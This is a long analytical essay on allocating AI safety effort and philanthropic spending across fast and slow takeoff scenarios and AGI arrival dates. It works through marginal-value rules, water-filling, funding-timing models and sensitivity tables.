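| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(The text of Thorstad's penultimate draft gives 160 centuries for two centuries of peril and a later risk of 0.1%. The formula and Thorstad's own table both give 16.)

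Reducing risk now is extremely valuable only if the current period of high risk ends soon and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad doubts that greater wisdom, economic growth or settling other planets would bring this about, and leaves aside the possibility that AI would.

Readers of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad's forum version of the argument, objected to its assumption that risk stays constant. One pointed out that the worlds that survive for many centuries are mostly those where the risk was lower than people feared, so expected risk should fall over time. Another thought that aligned AI and lasting treaties would probably bring risk close to zero, and that Thorstad's conclusion requires more than 99% confidence that nothing will bring it that low.

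Averaging over the possibilities supports the second reply. Suppose survival this century has a 50% chance of leading straight to a risk of 0.1% per century, and otherwise leaves the risk at 20% per century forever. Survival is then worth about 500 centuries, half of what it would be worth if safety were certain. Even a 1% chance of safety would make survival worth about 15 centuries, three times as much as no chance. When two scenarios differ in continuing risk, the ratio of their values is therefore close to the ratio of their chances of reaching lasting safety, unless those chances are very small.

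Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, summarises another of Thorstad's objections, that future populations may be much smaller than resources would allow because birth rates fall as countries get richer. Greenblatt replied that people may want to create vast numbers of digital minds. Future population size could greatly change the value of safety work as a whole, but it affects how to split effort only if it would differ between scenarios.

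On Thorstad's argument, avoiding AI takeover is worth less in scenarios where the other perils remain. The clearest example is a stalled takeoff, in which people might have the technology to make engineered pandemics but not the advanced AI that could protect against them. If the perils lasted ten centuries at 20% risk per century, and the risk then fell to 0.1% per century, surviving this century would be worth about 140 centuries. If a completed takeoff ended the perils this century, surviving this century would be worth 1,000 centuries.

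The length of a completed takeoff matters much less. Ten more years of takeoff would reduce the value by only about 2% if the risk were 20% per century, or by about 10% if it were 1% a year. A fast takeoff would have a large advantage only if it were much more likely to end in lasting safety. It might do so, for example, by putting civilisation under a single authority capable of managing every risk, a possibility Thorstad attributes to Bostrom. But if fewer than 20 people controlled that authority, Forethought would count the outcome as a failure.

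## Solving for the split

### The equal-marginal-value rule

If returns diminish from the first unit of effort onwards, the modeller can find the split with the highest expected value by equalising the marginal value of effort across all the scenarios that receive any.

If one more unit of effort is worth more aimed at fast takeoff than at slow takeoff, moving a unit from slow to fast raises the expected value. Each move lowers the marginal value of work on fast takeoff and raises it for slow takeoff, so further moves gain less and stop helping when the two values are equal. If no effort is left on slow takeoff before that point, the best split is a corner solution, with all effort on fast takeoff.

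Rao (2026), in *Optimal Practice Allocation Under Learning Saturation*, proves the rule for any number of activities, using the example of a martial artist dividing practice time between kicks. In the terms of the takeoff model, there is a single number λ such that

p × V × slope of C = λ in every scenario that receives effort

p × V × slope of C ≤ λ in every scenario that receives none

λ is what one more unit in the total budget would be worth. If every returns curve is smooth and always flattens as work increases, exactly one split meets both conditions.

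The US Navy developed the mathematics for splitting effort during the Second World War to hunt submarines (Hong, 2026, *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*). A submarine is in only one patch of sea. The searchers give each patch a probability, and each extra hour spent on a patch adds less to the chance of finding a submarine that is there. Splitting safety effort across takeoff scenarios is the same kind of problem, because only one scenario will happen.

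*On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) explains the solution in terms of a minimum rate of return. Searchers start with a high minimum and put effort only where the return is at least that high. They then gradually lower the minimum until they have used all their effort.

One of Hong's examples has two patches, and each extra unit of search in a patch cuts the remaining chance of missing a target there by the same fraction. If the target has a 70% chance of being in the likelier patch, and one unit of search would find a target there 63% of the time, the first 0.85 units should all go to that patch. The searchers should split anything beyond that equally between the two. So even with diminishing returns, it can be best to put a small enough budget entirely in one place.

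### A running example with logarithmic returns

With logarithmic returns, the slope is tractability divided by total work. If tractability is the same in every scenario, the marginal values are equal when total work is proportional to p × V. This gives the best split in two steps:

target total = scenario's share of p × V × (all effort + all other work)

effort aimed at the scenario = target total − other work in it

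If a scenario already has more than its target, it gets nothing. If tractability differs, it multiplies p × V.

The running example below uses invented numbers. The decision-maker has 100 units of effort, success is worth the same in both scenarios, and work on one scenario does not help in the other.

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 70% |
| Other work | 20 | 150 |
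| Target total (30% and 70% of 270) | 81 | 189 |
| Best split of the 100 units | 61 | 39 |
| Marginal value, before multiplying by tractability | 0.3 ÷ 81 = 0.0037 | 0.7 ÷ 189 = 0.0037 |

The decision-maker puts most of their effort into fast takeoff, even though it is the less likely scenario, because the rule matches everyone's combined effort to the probabilities rather than the decision-maker's alone. If they split their own effort 30 to 70, fast takeoff would get 50 units in total, well short of its target of 81.

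The next table shows how much that mistake would reduce the chance of success, assuming, as in earlier examples, that each doubling of total work adds five percentage points.

| Effort on fast takeoff | Effort on slow takeoff | Gain in the overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 61 | 39 | 4.19 points |
| 50 | 50 | 4.16 points |
| 30 | 70 | 3.92 points |
| 100 | 0 | 3.88 points |
| 0 | 100 | 2.58 points |

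An even split does almost as well as the best one. Near the best split, the two marginal values are nearly equal, so moving a few units either way changes little. The only serious error here is ignoring fast takeoff altogether, because that leaves that scenario with just 20 units.

The split that is best in advance will also look worse afterwards than some other split. Compared with the 61–39 split, aiming everything at slow takeoff would raise the chance of success by 2.0 points if slow takeoff happens, but lower it by 10.1 points if fast takeoff happens. Hong finds the same thing in searches, where a plan that is optimal on the searchers' own probabilities can have a lower true chance of finding the target than some other plan.

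### How other work changes the split

Each extra unit of work that others do on slow takeoff moves 0.3 units of the decision-maker's effort to fast takeoff. If others did 100 units of work on slow takeoff instead of 150, the best split would be 46 units on fast takeoff and 54 on slow. If they did 280, slow takeoff would already have its target of 70% of the 400 total units, so all 100 of the decision-maker's units would go to fast takeoff.

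Suppose the surge that Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagined brought other work on slow takeoff to 4,000 units, 200 times the 20 units on fast takeoff. All effort would then go to fast takeoff unless the budget exceeded about 1,700 units. Their advice to focus on fast takeoff is therefore right in this model even for a budget many times larger than the other work on fast takeoff. If the surge is only sevenfold, as in the running example, the same reasoning supports a split.

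The marginal values compared in earlier sections show which scenario should get more effort. If returns are logarithmic, the ratio of those values also shows how much more. In Cotton-Barratt's first model of arrival dates, the ratio was about 3.3, so total work on the early scenario would have to grow about 3.3-fold, with the later total unchanged, before extra effort was equally valuable in both.

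The logarithmic formula gives a strange answer when nobody else works on a scenario. The slope at zero is infinite, so the scenario always gets some effort, however unlikely it is. This happens because the curve is being used outside the range for which Cotton-Barratt proposed it. For a scenario with almost no work, a modeller should check that the first few units of effort could really achieve what the curve implies.

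### The order in which scenarios fill up

Engineers use the same calculation, which they call "water-filling", to divide a transmitter's power between communication channels. Stanford's *Convex optimization problems* slides picture a row of patches of ground at different heights. Water poured over them collects in the lowest patches first and rises to a common level, leaving any patch above that level dry.

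*Water Filling in Communications* (Gowers, Hill and colleagues) gives an example in which three channels start at heights of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 and share one unit of power. The channels get 0.53, 0.33 and 0.13 units respectively, which raises each to a height of about 1.33.

For takeoff scenarios, the patches also differ in width. Each scenario's width is its probability times its value, and its ground height is other work divided by that width. In the running example, the ground height starts at 20 ÷ 0.3 = 67 for fast takeoff and 150 ÷ 0.7 = 214 for slow takeoff. The first 44 units all go to fast takeoff, which raises its level to 214. The remaining 56 units raise both levels together, with 30% going to fast takeoff and 70% to slow.

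The best split therefore depends on the size of the budget, even when nothing else changes.

| Budget | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | Share aimed at fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| 44 | 44 | 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 61 | 39 | 61% |
| 400 | 151 | 249 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 331 | 669 | 33% |

As the budget grows, other work matters less and the split approaches the scenarios' probabilities. Two organisations that agree on every other input could still be right to choose different splits because one has a larger budget.

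With three or more scenarios, the formula can give one a negative amount and several others positive amounts. The modeller then has to drop the scenario with the negative amount, along with the other work on it, and recalculate. Only setting that amount to zero would leave the others adding up to more than the budget.

Suppose the 70% for slow takeoff consists of 50% for a slow takeoff that reaches superintelligence, which has 100 units of other work, and 20% for one that stalls, which has 200. The first calculation gives 106 units to fast takeoff, 110 to slow and −116 to stalled. Removing the stalled scenario leaves 220 units to divide in the ratio 30 to 50. The best split is then 62.5 units for fast takeoff and 37.5 for slow. If more than one scenario remains negative after a recalculation, the modeller repeats the step.

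### Thresholds and S-shaped curves

The equal-marginal-value rule can lead to the worst split if returns increase at first. In the earlier S-curve example with 100 units, an even split makes the marginal values equal but does far worse than putting everything into one scenario. On the steepening part of the curve, moving a unit to the scenario that already has more effort makes the next unit there more valuable, so expected value keeps rising as more effort moves the same way.

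Rao shows that when several activities have the same curve and count equally, the decision-maker should find the amount of effort at which success per unit is highest, give that amount to as many activities as the budget allows, and give the rest nothing. The proof assumes the budget is an exact multiple of this amount. On the S-curve from the earlier example, the amount is about 88 units. With five equally likely scenarios, no other work and 177 units of effort, the best plan is to split the effort equally between two scenarios and give the other three none.

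If success in each scenario requires a known amount of work and anything less is useless, dividing the effort becomes a knapsack problem, the problem of choosing which items to pack when they don't all fit. Suppose three scenarios have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, and need 90, 55 and 45 more units of work respectively. With 100 units, the decision-maker can secure either the most likely scenario or both of the others. Securing the other two is better because their combined probability is 60%.

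Knapsack problems can be very hard with many items, but a takeoff model has few scenarios. With two scenarios, a modeller can calculate the expected value of every split from 0–100 to 100–0 in steps of one unit. This works for any curve and is a useful check even when the equal-marginal-value rule should apply.

### Work that helps in both scenarios

So far, work aimed at one scenario has been useless in the other. With transfer, the modeller compares what a unit achieves in both. If a is the fraction of fast-targeted work that also helps in slow takeoff, and b is the fraction of slow-targeted work that also helps in fast takeoff, then

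value of a fast-targeted unit = marginal value in fast + a × marginal value in slow

value of a slow-targeted unit = marginal value in slow + b × marginal value in fast

The best split makes these two sums equal, unless it is a corner solution.

Suppose 60% of each kind of work in the running example transfers to the other scenario. The decision-maker's 100 units then count as 160 across the two scenarios, so total work is 330 and the target for fast takeoff is 99. Fast takeoff has 20 units of other work and would get 60 from the decision-maker even if all 100 units went to slow-targeted work, which leaves it 19 short. Each unit moved from slow-targeted to fast-targeted work adds only 0.4 to fast takeoff's total, so the decision-maker should aim 19 ÷ 0.4 = 47.5 units at fast takeoff and 52.5 at slow.

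The next table varies the amount of transfer, which is equal in both directions. Its last column compares the gain from aiming all effort at fast takeoff with the gain from the best split.

| Transfer in each direction | Best amount to aim at fast takeoff | Gain from aiming all 100 units at fast takeoff, as a share of the best gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61 | 92.5% |
| 20% | 59 | 95.8% |
| 40% | 55 | 97.7% |
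| 60% | 47.5 | 98.8% |
| 80% | 25 | 99.5% |
| 90% | 0 | 99.7% |

The best allocation to fast takeoff falls from 61 units to none, while the loss from choosing the wrong split shrinks to almost nothing. If most safety work would help at any takeoff speed, which speed it targets matters much less than how well it is done.

Unequal transfer has a larger effect. If 60% of fast-targeted work helps in a slow takeoff but only 20% of slow-targeted work helps in a fast one, all 100 units should go to fast takeoff. Even the last of those units is worth more there:

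fast-targeted: 0.3 ÷ 120 + 0.6 × 0.7 ÷ 210 = 0.0045

slow-targeted: 0.7 ÷ 210 + 0.2 × 0.3 ÷ 120 = 0.0038

Splitting the budget would be worthwhile only if it exceeded about 224 units, compared with 44 when nothing transfers. If the two fractions are swapped, all 100 units go to slow takeoff instead. The direction of transfer can therefore determine the whole split, and nobody appears to have measured it for takeoff speed.

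For arrival dates, Forethought gives a reason to expect more transfer from early scenarios to late ones. Work aimed at an early arrival builds a community of researchers who can turn to other problems if AI takes longer. Forethought adds that some work for later arrivals has to start now, so people can't always postpone it without losing something.

A similar argument may apply to speed. Techniques that are ready before a fast takeoff would also be ready before a slow one, whereas a plan that needs five years of takeoff to carry out is useless if takeoff lasts two months. But the transfer from fast to slow could be small, since a slow takeoff can make early work obsolete or lead companies to duplicate it. And some slow-takeoff work, such as finding ways for trusted AI to supervise stronger AI, could still help a little in a fast takeoff. A modeller should estimate a and b for each project,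 because these differences would be lost in an average for "safety research".

Some projects don't target either scenario. When the two marginal values are equal, as they are at the best split in the running example, such a project beats a targeted one if its usefulness in the two scenarios, relative to work designed for each, adds up to more than 100%. A project 60% as useful as targeted work in each scenario would therefore be the better choice. Cotton-Barratt leaned towards a portfolio of separate efforts for early and late AI over a single strategy meant to handle both well. In this model, that preference is right if general-purpose work totals less than 100%.

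### Why a small donor should usually pick one scenario

The 61–39 split is for someone who controls all 100 units. A donor who adds one unit to what the field is already doing faces a different problem. Suppose the field has split its effort evenly, so that fast takeoff has 70 units in total and slow takeoff has 200. Leaving out transfer, the marginal values are

fast takeoff: 0.3 ÷ 70 = 0.0043

slow takeoff: 0.7 ÷ 200 = 0.0035

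The donor's whole unit should go to fast takeoff. Dividing it 61–39, in imitation of the field's best split, would achieve about 7% less.

Economists have long made this argument about charity. In *Giving your all*, Landsburg (1997) considers someone who plans to give to both CARE, an aid organisation, and the American Cancer Society. Learning that another person had given to CARE wouldn't change where they wanted to give first, and their own gift to CARE wouldn't change it either. Econlib (2008) explains that unless a donor is extremely rich and extremely generous, their gift won't turn the world's most important cause into the second most important.

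*The one charity theorem* gives a short informal proof. Over a small enough range, any smooth curve is almost a straight line. If every option's curve is a straight line, the best choice is to put everything into the steepest. A donor who is unsure which is steepest can still average over the possibilities and put everything into the option with the highest expected slope.

The proof fails if the gift is large compared with the work it adds to, or if it could bring the total to a known threshold. An unknown threshold is less of a problem. A donor who can't predict what others will give doesn't know whether their money will bring the total to the threshold, so from their point of view each dollar slightly raises the chance of success.

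In the running example, even quite large donors count as "small". If the field spends 50 units on each scenario, a newcomer with up to about 16 units, or 16% of the field's budget, should put everything into fast takeoff. Beyond that, the marginal values are equal and the newcomer should divide the rest 30 to 70. Few donors to AI safety are that large, but Coefficient Giving is, so it should think about the whole split. The charity evaluator GiveWell likewise holds that larger funders have better reason to diversify, since they can't spend all their money effectively on the most important problem.

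A small donor's answer also depends on how the field currently splits its effort. If the field had put 70 units into fast takeoff and 30 into slow, the marginal values would be 0.0033 for fast and 0.0039 for slow, so the donor should choose slow takeoff. If the split were 61–39, the donor could choose either. A donor therefore needs to know the current split at least as much as the best one.

This can go wrong when many donors act at once. Suppose 40 donors with one unit each all see the 50–50 field and give to fast takeoff. Fast takeoff would end up with 110 units, when the best use of their money was 23 more units for fast takeoff and 17 for slow. *Philanthropic diversification*, an entry in an online reference on effective giving, cites this problem as a reason for donors to coordinate. They could also give one after another, checking the totals each time. In this example, the uncoordinated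 donors still achieve 95% of the possible gain.

S-shaped returns make coordination more important. With diminishing returns, small donors who follow the marginal values fill gaps and bring the field closer to its best split. On the early part of an S-curve, they add to whichever scenario is already ahead. That may be the right scenario, but it may be ahead only because it was funded first, in which case no small donor could improve the split by switching.

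Snowden (2019) concludes in *Should we give to more than one charity?* that giving to one charity maximises expected utility in simplified cases, but allows that there may be reasons to support several in more realistic ones. Differences between projects, such as personal fit, can also outweigh the advantage the model gives one scenario, which in the 50–50 field is only 22% for fast takeoff. Cotton-Barratt similarly concluded that because neither early nor late AI beat the other by several orders of magnitude, an unusually good opportunity in one would often be better than a typical opportunity in the other.

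### Conditions that favour spreading or concentrating

The shape of the returns curve affects how evenly the total work should be spread. If two scenarios have probabilities of 30% and 70% and get no other work, the best split is 30–70 with logarithmic returns and about 16–84 with square-root returns, which diminish more slowly. If returns never diminish, all the work should go to the more likely scenario.

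| Feature of the model | Favours spreading effort | Favours concentrating effort |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | They diminish steeply from the first unit | They follow an S-curve, and the budget is too small to get more than one scenario past the steep part |
| Budget | Large compared with other work | Too small to close the gap between the scenarios' marginal values |
| Marginal values before the decision-maker adds anything | Similar | Far apart, for example because one scenario already has more than its share of work |
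| Transfer | Low, or moderate and about equal in both directions | Mostly one way, which favours the scenario whose targeted work helps in both |
| Decision-maker | The field acting together, or a funder large enough to change the marginal values | One donor or researcher |

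## Letting effort and money build up over time

The calculations so far assume that the decision-maker uses all their effort at once, but a funder can save money and spend it later. Work for AI that arrives in two years has to start now, but much of the work for AI that arrives in twelve years can wait.

Suppose those two arrival dates are equally likely, a funder has 100 units of money, and others will do 50 units of work for each date. Returns are logarithmic, and work for one date doesn't help with the other. If savings don't grow, the funder should spend 50 units on each scenario. If savings double over the extra ten years, the funder should spend 37.5 units on the early scenario and save 62.5, which become 125. But if other people's work on the late scenario also doubles, from 50 units to 100, the funder should again split the money equally. Growth in savings favours the late scenario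 only if savings grow faster than other people's work.

Cotton-Barratt's second model covers only one effect of time, that work attracts more work. It leaves out that research goes out of date and that influence over AI developers may cost more once governments and large companies compete for it.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

The Center on Long-Term Risk's spending model, which Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer published in October 2022, includes all of these effects except outside work. It divides the future by when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, arrives rather than by takeoff speed. In the model, a single funder controls all the money the AI risk community has set aside for the problem. At each moment the funder chooses how much to spend on research and on influence, and how much to save. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and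 safe AI models. Influence is control over how AGI is developed, for example through personal connections or policy.

With the authors' best guesses filled in, three equations give the yearly changes in money (M), research (R) and influence (I):

change in M = r × M − spending on research − spending on influence

change in R = (spending on research)^0.3 − 0.03 × R

change in I = c × (spending on influence)^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I

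Savings grow at a rate r, which starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. Research loses 3% of its value each year and influence loses 25%. The I^0.3 term makes further influence cheaper for people who already have some. The factor c is how much influence a dollar buys compared with 2015. The paper's estimate of c is 0.6 in 2022, eventually falling to 0.02, which would make influence 30 times as expensive as in 2022.

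The exponents 0.3 and 0.2 mean that doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more new research, or 15% more new influence. This is a strong reason not to leave all the spending until the last moment. Spending $100 million a year for ten years produces five times as much research as spending $1 billion in one year, if none of the research goes out of date.

Research and influence combine into preparedness, S:

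S = (0.6 × R^0.3 + 0.4 × I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

The 0.3 in this formula sets how well one can replace the other. At 1, enough research could make up for having no influence at all. At much lower values, whichever is scarcer limits preparedness. The chance of success if AGI arrives at time t then follows the same S-shaped logistic curve as in earlier examples, with even odds at a preparedness of S0 and a steepness of l:

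Q(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−l × (S − S0)))

Finally, the funder maximises

U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt

This is the basic expected-value formula with a separate scenario for every possible arrival date. The probability of arrival at date t is p(t). The value of success, e^(−dt), falls by about 2% a year because another catastrophe might come first. Unlike in the one-period model, money spent in one year helps in every later scenario, to the extent that its results last, but in no earlier one.

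Optimal control theory, which extends the equal-marginal-value rule to decisions over time, gives a condition that the best schedule must meet. At each moment, the last dollar spent on research, the last dollar spent on influence and a dollar saved must all be worth the same. A computer program searches for a schedule that meets this condition throughout, starts from the funder's actual resources and leaves no money at the end. The program sometimes returns a schedule that no small change would improve, even though a very different one would be better.

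### How fast to spend

The table gives the best average yearly spending for 2022–2030, as a share of the funder's capital, and the gain in U over always spending 2% a year on research and 2% on influence. The authors thought the community was spending at most 3% a year.

| | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: best spending rate | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Easy: gain | 37.6% | 18.4% | 11.8% |
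| Medium: best spending rate | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Medium: gain | 39.3% | 14.9% | 12.0% |
| Hard: best spending rate | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |
| Hard: gain | 12.3% | 5.85% | 1.55% |

(The ranges in the "hard" row are there because the authors give different figures in different places.)

"Easy" means a 25% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022, "medium" means 10% and "hard" means 4%. The curves also differ in steepness, so reaching a 50% chance would take about 5.5 more units of preparedness in the easy case, 22 in the medium case and 64 in the hard case.

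A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is likely to come soon, but slower spending if it is likely to come later. This is probably because a funder with decades can let their money grow until it is enough to reach the steep part of the curve. With a median date of 2030, AGI would probably arrive before the money had grown that much.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The authors assumed that the funder started with $4 billion, roughly 15% of the money they thought effective altruists had. More than half of that larger total was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month.

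Funding has since grown a great deal. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a single AI safety grant of $160 million, about two-thirds of everything the funder had given to reduce AI risk by October 2022, when it was called Open Philanthropy. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away shares worth $112 billion at the company's stock-market launch. If 15% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive about $17 billion, four times the model's starting money.

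In the model, a funder with ten times as much money should spend a much larger share of it each year, and U rises from 0.32 to 0.67. Timelines have also shortened, so the 2030 column is now the most relevant. Both changes favour faster spending, but the table can't show how much faster.

Cook later reran the model with ranges instead of single guesses for nearly all the inputs. The best constant rate was only 4–6% a year, and the best plan with one rate change was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. Cook calls these results preliminary because they use few samples.

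### Betting on late or early arrival

Funders sometimes have reason to act as if AGI will come later than they expect, because they think they can do little about an early arrival. Cook and Corlouer call this a wager on long timelines and find that it is only occasionally right. For the wager to be right, success must be unlikely now but much easier to influence after a few decades of preparation. The discount rate must be low, so that a late success is worth nearly as much as an early one. Influence must also either stay fairly cheap or not matter much.

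In their example, the median date for AGI is 2030, but the chance of success would be only 0.1% if it arrived immediately. One more unit of preparedness would then add 0.01 percentage points to the chance of success, compared with 2.5 points halfway up the curve. A late scenario that the funder can bring to the halfway point could therefore justify most of the spending, even if it is quite unlikely. If the funder can't afford to reach the steep part of the curve, concentrating money on that scenario fails, and spending at a steadier rate is best.

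The opposite bet, spending fast although AGI will probably come late, can make sense if research is a poor substitute for influence, and influence either fades quickly or soon becomes expensive. The paper's example has a median date of 2050 and medium difficulty. If nobody will be able to afford enough influence by 2050, the scenarios that the funder can still improve are mostly early ones. A high discount rate also favours spending fast, because it makes late successes worth less.

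The authors want more research on betting on early arrival because people can make that bet only now. A funder who wrongly bets on late arrival can't go back and make the early bet, but one who wrongly bets on early arrival can't recover the money. Some work for a late arrival also has to start now, so saving can't replace it. One example is building a strong AI safety field in China, which Forethought expects to take a long time.

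### A warning before AGI

The model can include a "fire alarm", after which the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive and can quickly spend some of their savings. If the alarm comes six months ahead and the funder can spend 10% of their money in that time, U is 36% higher than with no alarm. With a year's notice and 20% of the money, it is 56% higher. Expecting an alarm also makes it best to spend faster before it comes, which surprised the authors. They guess that it works like having more money to start with.

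This feature is also the closest the model comes to representing takeoff speed. Cook and Corlouer suggest that anyone who expects a slow takeoff with very capable AI tools could treat it as an alarm period with high returns to research. They themselves guessed that returns would be very low, because only a few researchers inside the leading company would have the necessary access. They set the exponent for research at 0.05, so doubling the money would produce only 3.5% more research.

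The economist Phil Trammell found that the model's comparison of spending before and after the alarm mistakenly depends on the unit of money. Suppose the funder spends $500 million a year. Measured in millions, 500^0.05 is about a fifth of 500^0.3, so late research spending is much less productive, as intended. Measured in billions, 0.5^0.05 is larger than 0.5^0.3, so the same late spending appears more productive.

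Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after an alarm, and that the error doesn't reverse the intended effect because the model measures money in millions. This answers the objection for the spending table but not for the 36% and 56% gains. Cook called the alarm feature "subtly problematic" in a February 2025 comment on *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, and had still not calculated corrected results by then.

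### What better forecasts are worth

Cook also used the model to estimate how much a funder gains by changing their mind about timelines, using two forecasts with median AGI dates of 2027 and 2039.

| Change of view | U with the old plan | U with the new plan | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From certain of 2039 to certain of 2027 | 0.178 | 0.213 | 20% |
| From certain of 2027 to certain of 2039 | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |

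Cook's summary gives similar gains, 40% and 20%, but assigns the larger one to the change towards the earlier date. In the worked figures, the larger gain comes from the change towards the later date. This fits Cook's remark that the greatest gains go to people who are wrongly confident that AGI will come soon, since they spend money that could have grown.

If a funder's probability for the early forecast changes by less than ten percentage points, the revised plan is hardly better than the old one. Even after a change from 40% to 60%, revising the plan gains little. A funder who is already unsure which forecast is right therefore has little reason to delay spending while they refine their estimate.

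### Dickens's earlier model and the case of labour

Michael Dickens's *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a simpler model, in which donors decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research. They don't know how much research is necessary or when AGI will arrive. If AGI is expected around 2050, spending should peak at about 3% of capital a year. If the median arrival date is ten years away, donors should spend 5% a year for the first decade. If it is a century away, they should spend nothing for 50 years.

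These rates are far below most of Cook and Corlouer's, partly because Dickens assumes that money left over after AGI arrives safely is still valuable. In an earlier draft, Dickens counted only survival as valuable, which led to much faster recommended spending, sometimes of the whole budget at once. One reader thought the earlier draft was more sensible, since leftover money would matter very little compared with getting safe AGI. Dickens replied that the new assumption was not necessarily more realistic, but was a stronger test of whether shorter timelines call for faster spending.

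People can't save labour the way they save money, but they can spend time recruiting and training others. When a reader asked about this, Dickens ran the model with labour in place of money, assuming that the field had 1% of the labour it needed, that recruitment returned 20% a year, and that the median date for AGI was 2050. The model's best plan was to do nothing but recruit and train until 2050. This corner solution gives up on direct research for every scenario in which AGI arrives before 2050, and those scenarios together have half the probability.

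Cook and Corlouer's second model also treats people, skills, trust and money as a single stock of capacity, which the community can either build up or use for work that helps immediately. If the median date for AGI's arrival is 2030, the community should use 5–10% of its capacity each year. If the median is 2040 or 2050, it should use at most about 3% a year at first. Use is heaviest after the most likely arrival date, which one reader thought might be a reason to reject the model. Cook and Corlouer attribute this to capacity growing faster than the probability of AGI's arrival falls.

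### Limits and objections

The main model has about 40 inputs that users can set. Cook supplied the estimates and spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more".

The authors think the model's biggest weakness is that it leaves out research the funder doesn't pay for. They argue that a small amount of outside research can be ignored, while a very large amount would make the funder's spending irrelevant. But the amounts in between matter most for splitting effort. Because outside research grows over time, leaving it out can make late scenarios look more neglected than they are. With an S-shaped curve, though, that research could bring a hard late scenario within the funder's reach.

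The model also assumes that spending can't delay AGI. The authors doubt that this matters much if AGI arrives early, because they think funders could hardly delay it then, but they are less sure about late arrivals.

Trammell's broader objection was that the calculation suits someone who controls the whole AI safety budget, while a funder who controls only part of it has to predict how others will respond. If one large funder spends early, for example, others may decide to save. Trammell thought this called for game theory, which quickly becomes unmanageable as the modeller adds detail. Cook accepted the point but thought a single funder was a good enough approximation, since people in the field share the goal of avoiding an AI catastrophe.

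Another reader doubted that the community could spend so much more without doing harm. Funders might already be paying for every project they thought worthwhile, and a reputation for wasting money could damage the field. The model instead assumes there is always another useful project, though each is less valuable than the last.

### The 2026 dispute over saving

In the July 2026 Forethought podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that large donors should keep most of their money until AI begins to improve itself rapidly. They think investments could grow 10- to 100-fold, and that AI able to replace human workers would remove the difficulty of hiring. They think returns to late spending could be high, whereas Cook and Corlouer set them very low.

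According to Manifund's reply, *contra macaskill on saving money for the intelligence*, MacAskill's draft recommends that a large donor spend 5% of its current budget before the end of 2029. The reply recommends 30–50% instead. Even spending 50% works out to about 15% a year, which is lower than every rate in Cook and Corlouer's 2030 column, although those rates were for AI safety alone.

The reply's main argument is that other donors' money will grow too. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of all the relevant funding. If they wait until it grows to $10 billion, other donors' AI shares will have risen just as much, and the same donor might provide 1% of a trillion dollars a year. With logarithmic returns, that smaller share means much less impact. Cheap AI labour doesn't change this if everyone can buy it. Such labour favours saving mainly for donors who learn to use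 it sooner than others, and Forethought expects some donors to have that advantage for a while.

Calendar time is another point of dispute. Organisations need years to find out what works and earn trust, and *we need unhobbled donors* argues that policymakers' trust is especially hard to gain through late spending. MacAskill partly shares this concern, saying that the case for saving could fail if philanthropy can grow only through slow, real-world experience.

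The two sides may also have different priorities. One commenter on the Manifund reply suggested that MacAskill cares more about how good the future is if humanity survives than about preventing extinction. Someone with that priority loses less by saving.

Neither side gives a separate answer for each takeoff speed, but saving for the takeoff is also a bet that it will be slow. In a five-year takeoff, donors can try things, learn from mistakes and pay for large amounts of AI research, but in a two-month takeoff they may not have time to make grants.

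## Testing how far the answer depends on disputed inputs

Most inputs to a takeoff model are guesses, so the modeller needs to know which determine the answer. The simplest test is to change one input at a time and hold the others fixed.

### Varying one input at a time

In the running example, the recommended split is 61 of the 100 units for fast takeoff and 39 for slow. Each row below changes one input, and the last column shows how well the original 61–39 split would do if the new figure were correct.

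| Input changed | Best amount to aim at fast takeoff | Gain from the 61–39 split, as a share of the best gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 100% |
| Probability of fast takeoff 10%, not 30% | 7 | 75% |
| Probability 20% | 34 | 95% |
| Probability 40% | 88 | 97% |
| Other work on slow takeoff 75, not 150 | 38.5 | 96% |
| Other work on slow takeoff 300 | 100 | 94% |
| Other work on fast takeoff 10, not 20 | 68 | Over 99% |
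| Other work on fast takeoff 40 | 47 | 99% |
| Tractability twice as high in slow takeoff | 28 | 92% |
| Tractability twice as high in fast takeoff | 100 | 93% |
| Success worth 29% more in slow takeoff | 47 | 99% |
| Success worth 54% more in slow takeoff | 39 | 97% |
| Power-law returns, η = 0.3 | 42 | 98% |
| Power-law returns, η = 0.5 | 22 | 93% |
| Power-law returns, η = 0.7 | 0 | 81% |
| 60% of fast-targeted work transfers, 20% of slow-targeted | 100 | 95% |
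| 20% of fast-targeted work transfers, 60% of slow-targeted | 0 | 91% |

The recommended split goes from all slow-takeoff work at a 7% chance of fast takeoff to all fast-takeoff work at 44%. Each percentage point in between shifts 2.7 units of effort, and informed people disagree about the probability by more than this 37-point range.

The returns curve matters about as much. Replacing logarithmic returns with square-root returns (η = 0.5), which makes neglectedness matter less, moves 39 units, compared with 27 for cutting the probability from 30% to 20%.

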